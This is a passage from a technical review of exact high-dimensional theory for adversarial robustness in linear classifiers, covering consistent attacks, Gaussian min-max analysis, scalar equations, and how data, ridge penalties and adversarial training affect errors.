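The useful part of the sum grows in proportion to $n$ and the useless part in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so more data improves the alignment. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, the error formulas then give:

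| Examples per dimension | Alignment | Clean error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 29% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 20% | 13% | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 12% | 9% | 21% | 40% |

The averaging rule learns slowly. At $\alpha=10$ the Bayes-optimal estimator has a clean error of 4.4%, compared with 12% here.

The same calculation gives the variation between datasets at finite size. With 500 examples in 500 dimensions, the standard deviation across datasets is about 0.02 for the alignment and about 0.7 percentage points for the clean error. Both shrink like $1/\sqrt d$ at fixed $\alpha$, so the clean error's standard deviation is about 5 points in 10 dimensions and 0.07 points in 50,000.

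Unlike the error rates, the weights still vary from one dataset to another. At $\alpha=3$, two learners trained on separate datasets each have weights at about 36 degrees to the target's, but at 49 degrees to each other's. They have the same error rates but disagree on 27% of inputs. The parts of their weights orthogonal to the target's are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the best consistent attack on one learner has almost no effect on the other.

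### Training as a min-max problem

For most learning methods, $\hat w$ has no explicit formula. The weights are chosen to minimize an objective, so each weight depends on every training example in a complicated way. Vilucchio and colleagues consider robust empirical risk minimization, also called adversarial training. It evaluates a loss $\ell$ on each training example after the worst perturbation within a training budget $R$, measured in the $\ell_s$ norm, and adds a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. Setting $R=0$ gives ordinary training.

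If the loss never increases with the signed margin, the worst perturbation of every example is the one that lowers its signed margin most. By the dual-norm argument this is a drop of $R\|w\|_{s^*}$, so the learner minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-R\|w\|_{s^*}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

The training budget needs the same scaling as the attack budget. With $R=r/d^{1/s^*}$, the drop equals $rP^{1/s^*}$, where $P=\|w\|_{s^*}^{s^*}/d$ is another average over coordinates.

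Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let the vector $v$ hold the model's scores on them. The condition $v=Xw$ can become part of the cost with the help of a vector $u$ of multipliers:

$$\min_{w,v}\ \max_u\ \ u^\top(Xw-v)+\sum_i\ell\big(y_iv_i-rP^{1/s^*}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

Any violation of $v=Xw$ would let the maximization over $u$ drive the cost up without limit, so the minimum satisfies the condition.

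The random matrix now appears only in the product $u^\top Xw$, but it also determines the labels. To separate these two roles, we write $w=m\,w_\star+w_\perp$ as before. Then $Xw=m\,z+Xw_\perp$, where $z$ is the vector of target scores. The labels depend only on $z$, and the part of $X$ that acts on $w_\perp$ is Gaussian and independent of the labels.

### Replacing the data matrix with two vectors

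The convex Gaussian min-max theorem deals with problems of this form. Let $G$ be a matrix of independent standard Gaussians, let $g$ and $h$ be two independent vectors of the same kind, and let $\psi$ be any continuous function. The theorem compares the original problem $\mathcal C$ with a simpler one, $\mathcal A$:

$$\mathcal C=\min_w\max_u\ u^\top Gw+\psi(w,u),$$

$$\mathcal A=\min_w\max_u\ \|w\|_2\,g^\top u+\|u\|_2\,h^\top w+\psi(w,u).$$

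For 500 examples in 500 dimensions, $G$ contains 250,000 random numbers, while $g$ and $h$ contain 1,000 between them. For every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb P(\mathcal C<t)\le2\,\mathbb P(\mathcal A\le t),\qquad \mathbb P(\mathcal C>t)\le2\,\mathbb P(\mathcal A\ge t).$$

The first inequality is due to Yehoram Gordon and requires only that $w$ and $u$ range over closed, bounded sets. The second also needs these sets to be convex and $\psi$ to be convex in $w$ and concave in $u$. If both inequalities hold and $\mathcal A$ concentrates around some value, $\mathcal C$ concentrates around the same value. Without convexity, the simpler problem gives only a lower bound on the training cost.

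Adversarial training meets the convexity condition if the loss is convex and non-increasing, as the logistic, hinge and exponential losses are. The signed margin minus $R\|w\|_{s^*}$ is concave in $w$, and a convex, non-increasing function of a concave function is convex. The ridge penalty keeps the minimizer within a bounded region.

The theorem describes the minimum of the objective, but the error formulas depend on the weights that attain it. The usual way to study these weights is to apply the first inequality to weights whose $m$ or $\tau$ differs from the predicted value. If the minimum over those weights is clearly higher than the overall minimum, the learned weights cannot be among them. Vilucchio and colleagues use a more general result of this kind from a 2021 paper by Loureiro and colleagues. For any function of the rescaled weights that varies smoothly enough, the probability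 of a deviation larger than $t$ is at most $(C/t^2)e^{-knt^4}$, with positive constants $C$ and $k$, so any fixed deviation becomes exponentially unlikely as $n$ grows.

### The scalar equations

In the simpler problem, the examples interact only through a few overall quantities, such as the lengths of $w$ and $u$. Once those have values, the cost splits into one small minimization per example and one per weight. For example $i$, the starting point is

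$$\omega_i=m\,z_i+\sqrt{\tau-m^2}\,g_i,$$

which has the same distribution as the model's score on a new input. Training then moves this score to reduce the loss, at a quadratic cost set by a number $V$:

$$\min_v\left[\frac{(v-\omega_i)^2}{2V}+\ell\big(y_iv-rP^{1/s^*}\big)\right].$$

The minimum value, as a function of $\omega_i$, is the Moreau envelope of the loss. The minimizing $v$ is its proximal operator.

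For the hinge loss $\max(1-yv,0)$ with $V=0.5$, no training attack and a label of $+1$, the operator moves a score of 0.2 up by the full 0.5 to 0.7. It moves a score of 0.8 to 1, where the loss reaches zero, and leaves a score of 1.3 unchanged. Scores on training examples therefore differ from scores on new inputs, and $V$ controls how far training can shift them.

As $n$ and $d$ grow, the sums over examples and weights turn into expectations, and what remains is an optimization over eight numbers. Setting its derivatives to zero gives the scalar equations, also called self-consistent equations. For ordinary training with a ridge penalty, they reduce to

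$$\hat m=\frac{\alpha}{1-c^2}\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(z-\frac m\tau\omega\Big)f\Big],\qquad \hat\tau=\alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2],\qquad \hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega}\Big],$$

$$m=\frac{\hat m}{2\lambda+\hat V},\qquad \tau=\frac{\hat m^2+\hat\tau}{(2\lambda+\hat V)^2},\qquad V=\frac1{2\lambda+\hat V}.$$

Here $f$ is the shift $v-\omega$ divided by $V$, and the expectations are over a new input's target score $z$, model score $\omega$ and label $y$. The factor $z-(m/\tau)\omega$ is the part of the target score that the model score doesn't predict. The first line depends on the loss and the labels, and the second line depends on the penalty. The hats mark auxiliary quantities.

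The averaging rule provides a check. It corresponds to the linear loss $\ell(t)=-t$, for which $f=y$ whatever the score. The first line then gives $\hat m=\alpha\sqrt{2/\pi}$, $\hat\tau=\alpha$ and $\hat V=0$, so

$$c^2=\frac{\hat m^2}{\hat m^2+\hat\tau}=\frac{2\alpha}{\pi+2\alpha},$$

as before. The penalty only rescales the weights.

With most losses the two lines depend on each other. For least squares, with loss $\tfrac12(y-v)^2$, the shift is $f=(y-\omega)/(1+V)$. As the penalty goes to zero with $\alpha>1$, the solution is $V=1/(\alpha-1)$, $m=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and

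$$\tau-m^2=\frac{1-2/\pi}{\alpha-1}.$$

This is the textbook variance of a least-squares fit, where $1-2/\pi$ is the part of the label's variance that a linear function of the input cannot explain. At $\alpha=3$, the alignment is 0.88 and the consistent robust error at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$ is 27%, compared with 33% for the averaging rule.

Adversarial training adds the pair $P$ and $\hat P$. The quantity $\hat P$ acts as an extra penalty on $\|w\|_{s^*}^{s^*}$, and differentiating the reduced cost with respect to $P$ gives

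$$\hat P=\frac{\alpha r}{s^*}\,P^{-1/s}\,\mathbb E[y f].$$

For $s=2$ we have $P=\tau$, and $2\hat P$ is added to $2\lambda$ in the denominators. This equation is worth deriving again before programming the system, because Vilucchio and colleagues print it three times for an extended model with hidden variables, with three different prefactors and two different exponents, neither of which is $-1/s$. Their theoretical curves for that model fit simulations with adversarial training, which suggests misprints rather than a mistake in the computation.

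For losses such as the logistic, the equations have no solution in closed form. Vilucchio and colleagues start from random values, compute both sets of equations in turn and mix each new value with the old one:

$$x_{\rm next}=\mu\,x_{\rm new}+(1-\mu)\,x_{\rm old},\qquad 0<\mu\le1.$$

This damping steadies the iteration without changing its solution, because a fixed point of the original update is also a fixed point of the damped one. The iteration stops when no quantity changes by more than $10^{-5}$. Each pass needs only one-dimensional minimizations and integrals, so the amount of computation does not grow with $d$. An outer search then varies $r$ and $\lambda$ to find the training settings with the lowest error.

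### From two numbers to the errors

Theorem 3.12 of Vilucchio and colleagues converts $m$ and $\tau$ into the consistent errors, for ridge regularization, $\ell_2$ adversarial training and noiseless labels. In the proportional limit,

$$E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}\to\mathbb P\big[\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\omega<\tilde\varepsilon\,\mathcal A\big],\qquad E_{\rm bnd}^{\rm cns}\to\mathbb P\big[0<\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\omega<\tilde\varepsilon\,\mathcal A\big],$$

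where $z$ and $\omega$ are again a new input's target score and model score, and

$$\mathcal A=\sqrt{2(\tau-m^2)}\left(\frac{\Gamma\big(\frac{q^*+1}{2}\big)}{\sqrt\pi}\right)^{1/q^*}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. From now on, $\mathcal A$ denotes this constant, not the simpler min-max problem.

The product $\tilde\varepsilon\mathcal A$ is the reach of a consistent attack. Its first ingredient is $\sqrt{\tau-m^2}$, the length of $\hat w_\perp$ divided by $\sqrt d$. The rest, including the factor $\sqrt2$, is $(\mathbb E|\xi|^{q^*})^{1/q^*}$ for a standard Gaussian $\xi$, which converts that length into the dual norm of a vector with Gaussian entries:

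| Attack norm q | Dual norm q* | Gaussian factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 4 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.87 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.80 |

The last entry is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For the averaging rule at $\alpha=3$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, switching from an $\ell_2$ to an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the consistent robust error from 33% to 30%. As $q$ approaches 1, the factor grows without bound, another sign that the rescaled budget fails there.

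This kind of training treats all directions orthogonal to $w_\star$ alike, so $\hat w_\perp$ points in a uniformly random one of them and its entries look Gaussian. In the limit, the orthogonal projection of $\hat w$ onto the target's line is the nearest point in the dual norm for every $q>1$, unlike in the earlier three-dimensional example. This is because adding a multiple of the target's weights to independent, symmetric noise cannot lower the average of $|\cdot|^{q^*}$, so the attacker's best value depends only on the noise.

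If the training perturbations use another norm, the learner no longer treats those directions alike and the entries of $\hat w$ need not be Gaussian. The reach still has a limit, but finding it requires a separate minimization over the multiple of $w_\star$. The proof also covers noisy labels if $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ is replaced by the true label $y$, drawn with the probability that the link assigns to $z$.

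For an unrestricted attack, $\tau$ replaces $\tau-m^2$ in the constant, a limit that Vilucchio and colleagues credit to Tanner and colleagues.

### The replica check

Vilucchio and colleagues also derive the scalar equations with the replica method from statistical physics. The method treats the training cost as an energy and assigns each weight vector a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}}$. As $\beta$ grows, this distribution concentrates on the minimizers of the cost. They then compute the average of $\log Z$ over datasets, where $Z$ is the sum of these exponentials over all weight vectors.

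Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, but averages of powers are often manageable. The method relies on the identity

$$\mathbb E\log Z=\lim_{k\to0}\frac{\partial}{\partial k}\,\mathbb E\,Z^k.$$

For a whole number $k$, $Z^k$ describes $k$ copies, or replicas, of the learner, all trained on the same data. After averaging over the data, the problem depends only on the overlaps between the copies and the target.

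The identity is correct, but its use here is not rigorous. The method calculates the result for whole numbers $k$ and extends it to $k=0$ without proving that the extension is unique. It also exchanges the order of limits and assumes that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, an assumption called replica symmetry. The replica method therefore can't replace the proof, but it serves as a check. It derives the equations differently, so an algebraic mistake in one derivation would probably make the results disagree.

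Vilucchio and colleagues report exact agreement. The printed equations agree except for the $\hat P$ equation, where the exponents differ. This discrepancy doesn't affect ordinary training, where $r=0$ makes $\hat P$ zero.

### Earlier exact results for robust classification

Formulas for the exact errors of adversarially trained linear models first appeared around 2020. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani calculated the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs and $\ell_2$ attacks. Two papers from about the same time covered classification. In one, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analysed adversarial training for two Gaussian clouds and extended the analysis to support vector machines.

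The other was by Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. They covered both Gaussian clouds and labels generated by a target score, with ridge regularization and inputs of unequal variance. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they used the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to reduce training to an optimization over eight numbers. Three of these determine the robust error, one of which is the limiting drop in margin caused by the training attack. That drop divided by the training budget is the dual norm of the weights, so the same solution gives the error for any test budget.

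Tanner and colleagues use three matrices to give the data, the attack and the defence separate geometries. The attack can then move an input further in some directions than in others, and the learner can protect some directions more than others. Besides $m$ and $\tau$, their solution needs two numbers, the length of the weights as the attack measures it and the length as the defence measures it. They proved the result with a different method, an algorithm called generalized approximate message passing, which converges to the trained weights. A scalar recursion called state evolution tracks the algorithm's progress, and at convergence the recursion becomes the system of scalar equations.

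In their earlier paper on the geometry of regularization, Vilucchio and colleagues allowed any attack norm $\ell_p$ with $1<p\le\infty$ and a penalty in a possibly different norm. They gave equations with a single solution for $m$, $\tau$ and the dual norm of the weights. The 2026 paper takes its values of $m$ and $\tau$ from these equations for a learner that sees all the relevant inputs.

All of these papers on classification calculated the error under unrestricted attacks. Their equations already contained the numbers needed to calculate a consistent error, since $m$ and $\tau$ together give the length of $\hat w_\perp$, but a definition that used them was missing. Tanner and colleagues had thanked Lenka Zdeborová for ideas about a "class-preserving error", and she co-wrote the 2026 paper that introduced the consistent errors.

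### Simulations at finite size

To test the formulas, Vilucchio and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated data with $d=500$. They compared attack budgets using $\alpha=1$, ordinary training and a ridge penalty of $\lambda=10^{-3}$, repeating the experiment ten times. They report good agreement with the limiting curves, from which they estimate that flipping half of the classifier's answers takes a rescaled $\ell_2$ budget of about 1. At the same $\alpha$, the averaging rule gives a similar budget of $\tilde\varepsilon=0.86$ for a consistent attack on half of the inputs.

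The paper plots the agreement but gives no numerical measure of the gap. If the averaging rule's spread of 0.7 percentage points is typical, the mean of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the comparison could detect a discrepancy of one point in the clean error.

A second comparison, again with $d=500$ and ten runs, varies $\alpha$ under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It uses non-robust training according to the caption, but according to the appendix, Vilucchio and colleagues tuned the training budget $r$ together with $\lambda$, so it is unclear how well this comparison tests the equations for adversarial training.

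Other teams found similar agreement between theory and simulation. Taheri and colleagues trained with the hinge loss on two Gaussian clouds in only 200 dimensions and averaged 20 experiments, each with 3,000 test inputs. Tanner and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions. These simulations draw their data from the distributions the theory assumes, so they support the algebra and show that a few hundred dimensions are enough for the limit to be a good approximation. They don't test whether the assumptions suit other data.

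### Gaussian inputs

A model's score is a weighted sum of many input coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and no small group of them dominates the sum, then by the central limit theorem the sum is nearly Gaussian, even when the individual coordinates are not. Gaussian universality is the stronger claim that the trained classifier's errors also match those for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance.

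Both papers by Vilucchio and colleagues cite proofs of universality, mostly from 2022 and 2023, including proofs for random-features models (two-layer neural networks with a fixed first layer) and for mixtures of Gaussians. The proof by Taheri and colleagues requires Gaussian inputs, but in their simulations the predictions also held for other sub-Gaussian inputs, whose extreme values are no more frequent than a Gaussian's.

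The averaging rule shows how universality can fail. Suppose every coordinate of the input is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability. The covariance is still $I/d$. If the target weights are spread over many coordinates, the target score is nearly Gaussian and the earlier results hold. But if the target is a single coordinate, its score is always $+1$ or $-1$. Then $m$ tends to $\alpha$ instead of $0.80\,\alpha$, and the signed margin becomes a Gaussian with mean $\alpha$ and variance $\alpha$. At $\alpha=3$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$ the errors change considerably:

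| Inputs and target | Clean error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs, any target | 20% | 33% |
| Binary inputs, target spread over many coordinates | 20% | 33% |
| Binary inputs, target on one coordinate | 4% | 11% |

In the last row no input lies near the target's boundary, so the labels are easier to learn. The target's direction matters for binary inputs but not for Gaussian inputs, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation.

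A proof that the clean error is universal establishes the limit of the two scores' joint behaviour. The reach of an attack also depends on the dual norm of the weights, which for $q\ne2$ reflects how the weights are distributed over the coordinates. The proof does not by itself determine that distribution.

In the image experiments mentioned earlier, a linear rule on random features supplies the true labels. Vilucchio and colleagues ran these experiments on two pairs of classes, handwritten 0s against 1s and sandals against ankle boots. They turned each image's 784 pixels into 784 features, half of them cosines and half sines of random combinations of the pixels. They trained a second classifier with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and averaged the results over ten runs with 1,000 test images each. The errors moved in the directions the Gaussian theory predicts. Vilucchio and colleagues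 don't claim that the values match, so the experiments support the theory's trends more than the percentages it predicts.

### Isotropy, convexity and the fixed ratio

Theorem 3.12 assumes isotropic inputs, which have equal variance in every direction. This leaves fewer quantities to track, because the spread of the model's scores determines the length of its weights. When the variances differ, it no longer does, so the calculation has to track both, as Taheri and colleagues and Tanner and colleagues do for unrestricted attacks. A version of Theorem 3.12 for unequal variances would need the length of $\hat w_\perp$ in addition to the covariance of the two scores.

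Even the more general results of Taheri and colleagues require all variances to stay between two positive constants as $d$ grows. The power-law variances discussed earlier violate this condition. If the variances decay fast enough, a few directions account for most of the total variance, and sums over directions no longer behave like averages over many terms. The errors could then vary from dataset to dataset even in very high dimension.

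The two-sided comparison used here requires convexity, which excludes neural networks with trained hidden layers and linear classifiers that directly minimize the number of mistakes. Convexity may not be essential for every linear problem, since Vilucchio and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of the replica formula for non-convex generalized linear models.

The argument also requires the cost to have a minimizer, which a convex loss does not guarantee. When the labels are noiseless, the target linearly separates the training examples. Without a penalty ($\lambda=0$), ordinary training with the logistic loss can then keep lowering the cost forever by lengthening the weights. Vilucchio and colleagues state their assumptions for $\lambda\ge0$, but for ordinary logistic training on noiseless labels the argument requires $\lambda>0$.

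The last assumption is that $n/d$ stays fixed. An application has only one $n$ and one $d$, and people usually use their ratio as $\alpha$. The simulations suggest that this works well when both are in the hundreds and $\alpha$ is moderate. The theorem does not cover cases where the number of examples grows faster than the dimension, such as the $d^{3/2}$ examples that a Bayes-optimal learner seems to need against an unscaled budget.

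For the averaging rule, the law of large numbers applies however fast $n$ and $d$ grow relative to each other, so the formula $c^2=2n/(\pi d+2n)$ holds whenever both are large. Under a fixed, unscaled $\ell_2$ budget, this learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d^2$ to keep the share of vulnerable inputs constant.

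## How data, regularization and adversarial training change the vulnerability

A consistent attack on an input exists when the budget times $D$ is at least the input's margin, where $D$ is the dual-norm distance from the model weights to the line through the target weights. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude from this condition that a classifier can be made less vulnerable by aligning it better with the target or by reducing $D$. They regard alignment as largely outside the practitioner's control. They suggest reducing $D$ by penalizing the dual norm of the weights during training, because $D$ cannot exceed that norm.

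### Better alignment or a smaller distance

Halving every weight halves both $D$ and every margin, so the same inputs stay vulnerable. A regularization penalty helps only if it reduces $D$ relative to the typical size of the scores. Under an $\ell_2$ budget and with equal variances, that ratio is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so it falls only if the alignment $c$ improves.

Under other norms, the ratio can change while the alignment stays the same. For example, with an alignment of 0.9 and a rescaled $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\tilde\varepsilon=1$, a classifier has a consistent robust error of 32% if the misaligned part of its weights is Gaussian noise on all coordinates, but 19% if noise with the same $\ell_2$ norm is confined to a tenth of them. The clean error is 14% in both cases. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every coordinate a little, which helps less when few coordinates carry misaligned weight.

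### Adversarial training as a penalty

With a non-increasing loss $\ell$, adversarial training of a linear model lowers every signed margin $M_i=y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ by the same amount, $a=R\|w\|_{s^*}$, as the previous section showed. If $a$ is small, the training loss is approximately

$$\sum_i\ell(M_i-a)\;\approx\;\sum_i\ell(M_i)\;+\;R\,\|w\|_{s^*}\sum_i\big(-\ell'(M_i)\big).$$

Adversarial training therefore adds a penalty on the dual norm, and the data determine its strength. With the logistic loss, an example contributes $1/(1+e^{M_i})$ to the last sum, which is 0.5 on the boundary and 0.007 at a signed margin of 5. The penalty weakens as the model fits the examples better, whereas a ridge penalty does not.

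For small training budgets, Tanner and colleagues approximate adversarial training with a penalty that has one term proportional to the norm of the weights and another proportional to its square. Training with this penalty gave errors that behaved similarly to those of adversarial training, but it was less stable numerically.

A ridge penalty did not fully replace adversarial training. Even with equal variances and the best ridge penalty for each training budget, the clean error still depended on the budget, because adversarial training also changes which examples matter most. Among weights of a given norm, it is equivalent to ordinary training with a loss shifted by $a$, and a different loss generally leads to a different weight direction.

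Suppose a linear classifier can get every training example right even after $\ell_2$ perturbations of size $R$. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, adversarial training with budget $R$ then approaches the same direction as ordinary logistic training. Ordinary training approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest distance from a training example to the boundary. Adversarial training subtracts $R$ from all of these distances, so the same direction is still the best. An $\ell_2$ training budget therefore affects the final classifier only if it exceeds the largest margin that the data allow.

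### A worked example with an $\ell_\infty$ budget

The averaging rule from the previous section, which adds up the labelled inputs, minimizes the linear loss $\ell(t)=-t$ with a ridge penalty. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of adversarial training exactly. Let $b=\sum_i y_ix_i$ be the ordinary solution. With an $\ell_\infty$ training budget of $R=r/d$, the learner minimizes

$$-\langle w,b\rangle+\alpha r\,\|w\|_1+\lambda\|w\|_2^2,$$

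so each weight is

$$\hat w_j=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\alpha r,\,0)}{2\lambda}.$$

Adversarial training pulls every entry of $b$ towards zero by $\alpha r$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. The table shows the result for one example per dimension and an $\ell_\infty$ test budget of $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$. The "even" target has weights of $+1$ and $-1$. The "sparse" target has equally large weights on a tenth of the coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

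| Target | Training budget r | Clean error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 28.6% | 42.0% | 46.3% |
| Even | 0.5 | 30.6% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Even | 1 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Sparse | 0 | 28.6% | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| Sparse | 0.5 | 26.1% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| Sparse | 1 | 24.5% | 31.5% | 34.1% |

For the sparse target, adversarial training mostly removes noise, and all three errors fall. For the even target, it removes signal along with noise. Training with $r=0.5$ then lowers the robust error from 46.3% to 45.0% but raises the consistent robust error from 42.0% to 44.1%, so measuring only the robust error would make the training look helpful.

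This weakens the argument for the dual-norm penalty as a defence against consistent attacks. For the even target, training with $r=0.5$ lowers the dual norm by 17% relative to the spread of the scores, but $D$ rises by 2% on the same scale. The dual norm is an upper bound on $D$, so lowering it does not necessarily lower $D$. At $r=1$, $D$ equals the dual norm. By then 54% of the weights are zero, and the attacker can use those coordinates to restore the target's score without affecting the model's.

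### Matching the penalty to the attack

An explicit penalty can also use the dual norm. In their earlier paper on the geometry of regularization, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues combined adversarial training with penalties of the form $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|^p$ and asked which order $p$ gives the lowest error. All their results are for unrestricted attacks.

Besides exact high-dimensional equations for the errors, they derive a bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for any data distribution. It depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The part of the bound due to the attack is proportional to

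$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_w\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the attack norm and the maximum runs over the weights that the penalty allows. A larger attack budget makes this part more important, which favours a penalty that directly controls the dual norm. The bound may be far from the true error, so they used the exact equations to compare penalties.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.2, one analysis compared penalties of order 1, 2 and 3, each with its strength tuned. When training examples were scarce, the order-1 penalty, which matches the dual of the attack norm, gave the lowest robust error. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the theoretical curves. The advantage came from the boundary error. As the number of examples per dimension went to zero, this error also went to zero under the order-1 penalty, but not under the other two.

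That advantage is limited when there is almost no data, because the penalty makes the classifier harder to attack but no more accurate. Every method then has a clean error close to 50%, so the order-1 classifier has a robust error of about 50% too, compared with about 56% for a classifier with Gaussian weights under the same attack.

With one example per dimension, the best penalty order moved gradually from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grew, passing through the orders in between. An order-2 penalty suits unperturbed Gaussian data, and an order-1 penalty becomes worthwhile only once the attacker can do enough damage. Order 1 beat order 2 only when the budget was large and there were few examples.

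The same pattern appeared for attacks that can move inputs further in some directions than in others. If a matrix $\Sigma_\delta$ defines the attack norm, the matching penalty is $w^\top\Sigma_\delta^{-1}w$. This penalty gave the lowest robust error of those tested, and its advantage grew with the attack budget.

The choice of training algorithm can affect robustness even when the objective has no penalty, because different descent methods favour different norms. The journal version of the paper cites earlier proofs that gradient descent on an unpenalized loss behaves like training with a ridge penalty that weakens as training continues.

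### More training data

Vilucchio and colleagues plot the errors against the number of training examples per dimension, $\alpha$, for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. All the errors fall steadily as $\alpha$ grows. The robust and consistent robust errors start at the same value, but the consistent robust error falls faster.

With very little data, the model's weight vector is almost orthogonal to the target's, so a consistent attacker, which must preserve the true label, can move inputs almost exactly along the model's weights. More data improves the alignment, so less of the weight vector lies in directions this attacker can use. An unrestricted attacker can still push inputs across the true boundary, so the robust error against it cannot fall below the perfect classifier's error under the same attack.

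For noiseless labels and an $\ell_2$ budget, the error formulas also give the ratio between the clean and consistent robust errors of a well-aligned classifier:

$$\frac{E_{\rm rob}^{\rm cns}}{E_{\rm clean}}\;\longrightarrow\;1+\sqrt{2\pi}\int_0^{\tilde\varepsilon}\Phi(u)\,du\qquad\text{as }c\to1.$$

As a classifier becomes accurate, the ratio of its consistent robust error to its clean error approaches 1.75 at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$ and 2.7 at $\tilde\varepsilon=1$. Data that halves an accurate classifier's clean error therefore also halves its consistent robust error. For the averaging rule at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, going from 10 to 100 examples per dimension lowers the clean error from 12% to 4% and the consistent robust error from 21% to 7%, but the robust error only from 40% to 38%.

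The caption and appendix describe the training behind these curves differently. The main text matches the appendix, which also gives the most detail, so the curves probably show adversarial training with a tuned $\ell_2$ budget $r$. But the tuning could have led to $r=0$, and the paper doesn't report the values.

The difference probably has little effect on the curves. With equal variances and $\ell_2$ adversarial training, the clean error, the robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack and the consistent robust error all depend on the weights only through the alignment, and all fall as the alignment rises. The same settings therefore minimize all three, and adversarial training can help only by improving the alignment. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression with a well-chosen ridge penalty comes extremely close to the best possible clean error on noiseless labels. If the plotted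 classifiers also used the logistic loss, adversarial training had almost nothing left to improve.

Tanner and colleagues prove a related result for unrestricted attacks. If all features have the same variance and are equally easy to attack, then for large $\alpha$, changing the training budget changes the clean and robust errors by at most a constant divided by $\alpha$. Any benefit of adversarial training on such data therefore vanishes as the amount of data grows.

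### Fitting the training data exactly

More data does not help every learner at every stage. Donhauser and colleagues (2021) argue that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when the labels contain no noise, and that a ridge penalty can prevent this. Vilucchio and colleagues class this paper as a study of label-preserving attacks.

The effect is easiest to see in regression, where the label is the target's score. Suppose there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the learner picks the shortest weights that fit them exactly. These weights are the projection of $w_\star$ onto the space spanned by the inputs, so $m=\tau=\alpha$. Now multiply them by a number $k$. The average squared error without an attack and the change in score that a consistent $\ell_2$ attacker can cause are

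$$1-2k\alpha+k^2\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde\varepsilon\,k\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The first expression is smallest at $k=1$, the exact fit, so a slight reduction in $k$ barely changes it. The second falls in proportion to $k$. Some shrinkage therefore always reduces the error under attack. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, the exact fit has an average squared error of 0.50 without an attack and 0.84 under the worst consistent attack. Reducing $k$ to 0.7 raises the error without an attack to 0.55 and lowers the error under attack to 0.78.

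This argument doesn't apply to classification, because multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change a classifier's predictions. A ridge penalty can therefore improve a classifier only by changing the direction of its weights. With equal variances and otherwise ordinary training, the penalty that gives the lowest clean error also gives the lowest consistent robust error, since both errors depend only on the alignment.

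An exact fit can still do great harm to a classifier if it means matching scores rather than signs. Take the shortest weights whose scores equal the noiseless labels, $+1$ or $-1$, on every training example, or the least-squares weights when there are too many examples to fit. The scalar equations of the previous section give these errors at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$ under the 2-norm:

| Examples per dimension | Alignment | Clean error | Consistent robust error |
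|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 34% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 38% | 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 21% | 34% |

As $\alpha$, the ratio of training examples to dimensions, rises from 0.5 to 1, more data makes the classifier worse. The target's scores vary from input to input, but the learner has to output exactly one of two label values on every training example. As the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, it can do this only with a very long weight vector whose direction is almost random. A strong ridge penalty turns the learner into the averaging rule, which at $\alpha=1$ has a clean error of 29% and a consistent robust error of 46%.

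Fitting every training label correctly does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. For a classifier trained with a convex classification loss, almost no ridge penalty and apparently one example per dimension, Vilucchio and colleagues report values of $m$ and $\tau$ that correspond to an alignment of 0.69. That alignment would give a clean error of 26% and a consistent robust error of 42%, both lower than with the averaging rule.

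Regression results, such as Peng and Yang's 2026 work on interpolation, apply to classifiers only to a limited extent. In noiseless regression, $d$ independent examples determine the target weights exactly, so no consistent attack remains. Binary labels never determine continuous weights exactly. An exact fit in regression also fixes the score of every training example, but in classification it fixes only the sign of each score, which leaves many possible directions.

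### Correct examples that raise the clean error

If a perturbation leaves the target's score unchanged, the original label is still correct for the perturbed input, and we can add both to the training set. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding such examples can still raise the clean error in noiseless linear regression. Wrong labels cannot explain the increase, since the labels are correct. A conflict between the most accurate predictor and the most robust one cannot explain it either, since the target has zero clean error and zero robust error.

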